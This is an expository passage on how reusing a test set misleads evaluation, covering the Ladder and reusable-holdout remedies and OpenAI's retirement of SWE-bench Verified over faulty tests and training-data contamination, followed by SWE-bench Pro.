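*The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's paper on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, shows how badly reusing a test set can mislead. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and someone submits 1,000 verifiers that guess at random. About half will score above 50% by luck, and a majority vote among those will score about 71% on the test set but 50% on new data. This can happen without cheating, because a search that keeps whatever scored well does much the same thing more slowly. An anchor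 used to decide every replacement of an evaluator carries the same risk.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so a search can't exploit small differences that are due to luck. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues propose comparing each result on the test set with the same result on the training data. If the two are close, the system returns the training figure. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test figure with added noise. Each large difference uses up part of a fixed budget, and developers need a new test set when the budget runs out.

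Both methods protect a test set from overfitting but can't keep it relevant as the search moves. Dynamic benchmarks address this by adding new cases, which also need labels.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has shown both kinds of wear, as well as mistakes in its tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented it as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it has 500 tasks, each based on a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to fix the problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Developers across the industry used the benchmark to compare their models.

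*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an honest model could score at most about 84%, not far above the best score.

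OpenAI's other reason was that models' training data had included some of the tasks and their solutions. A model that remembers the original fix may pass a faulty test, because the fix contains the details that the test wrongly requires. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore come from remembering more solutions instead of programming better.

The audit checked for correct solutions that the tests rejected. It could not show how many wrong solutions the tests accepted, because that would require auditing the tasks that models passed.

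OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and are drawn from public and private code. In a later review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it then examined this benchmark too. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro*, a page on a coding company's website, that OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation by August 2026, and that part of the rise in scores did not come from better models.
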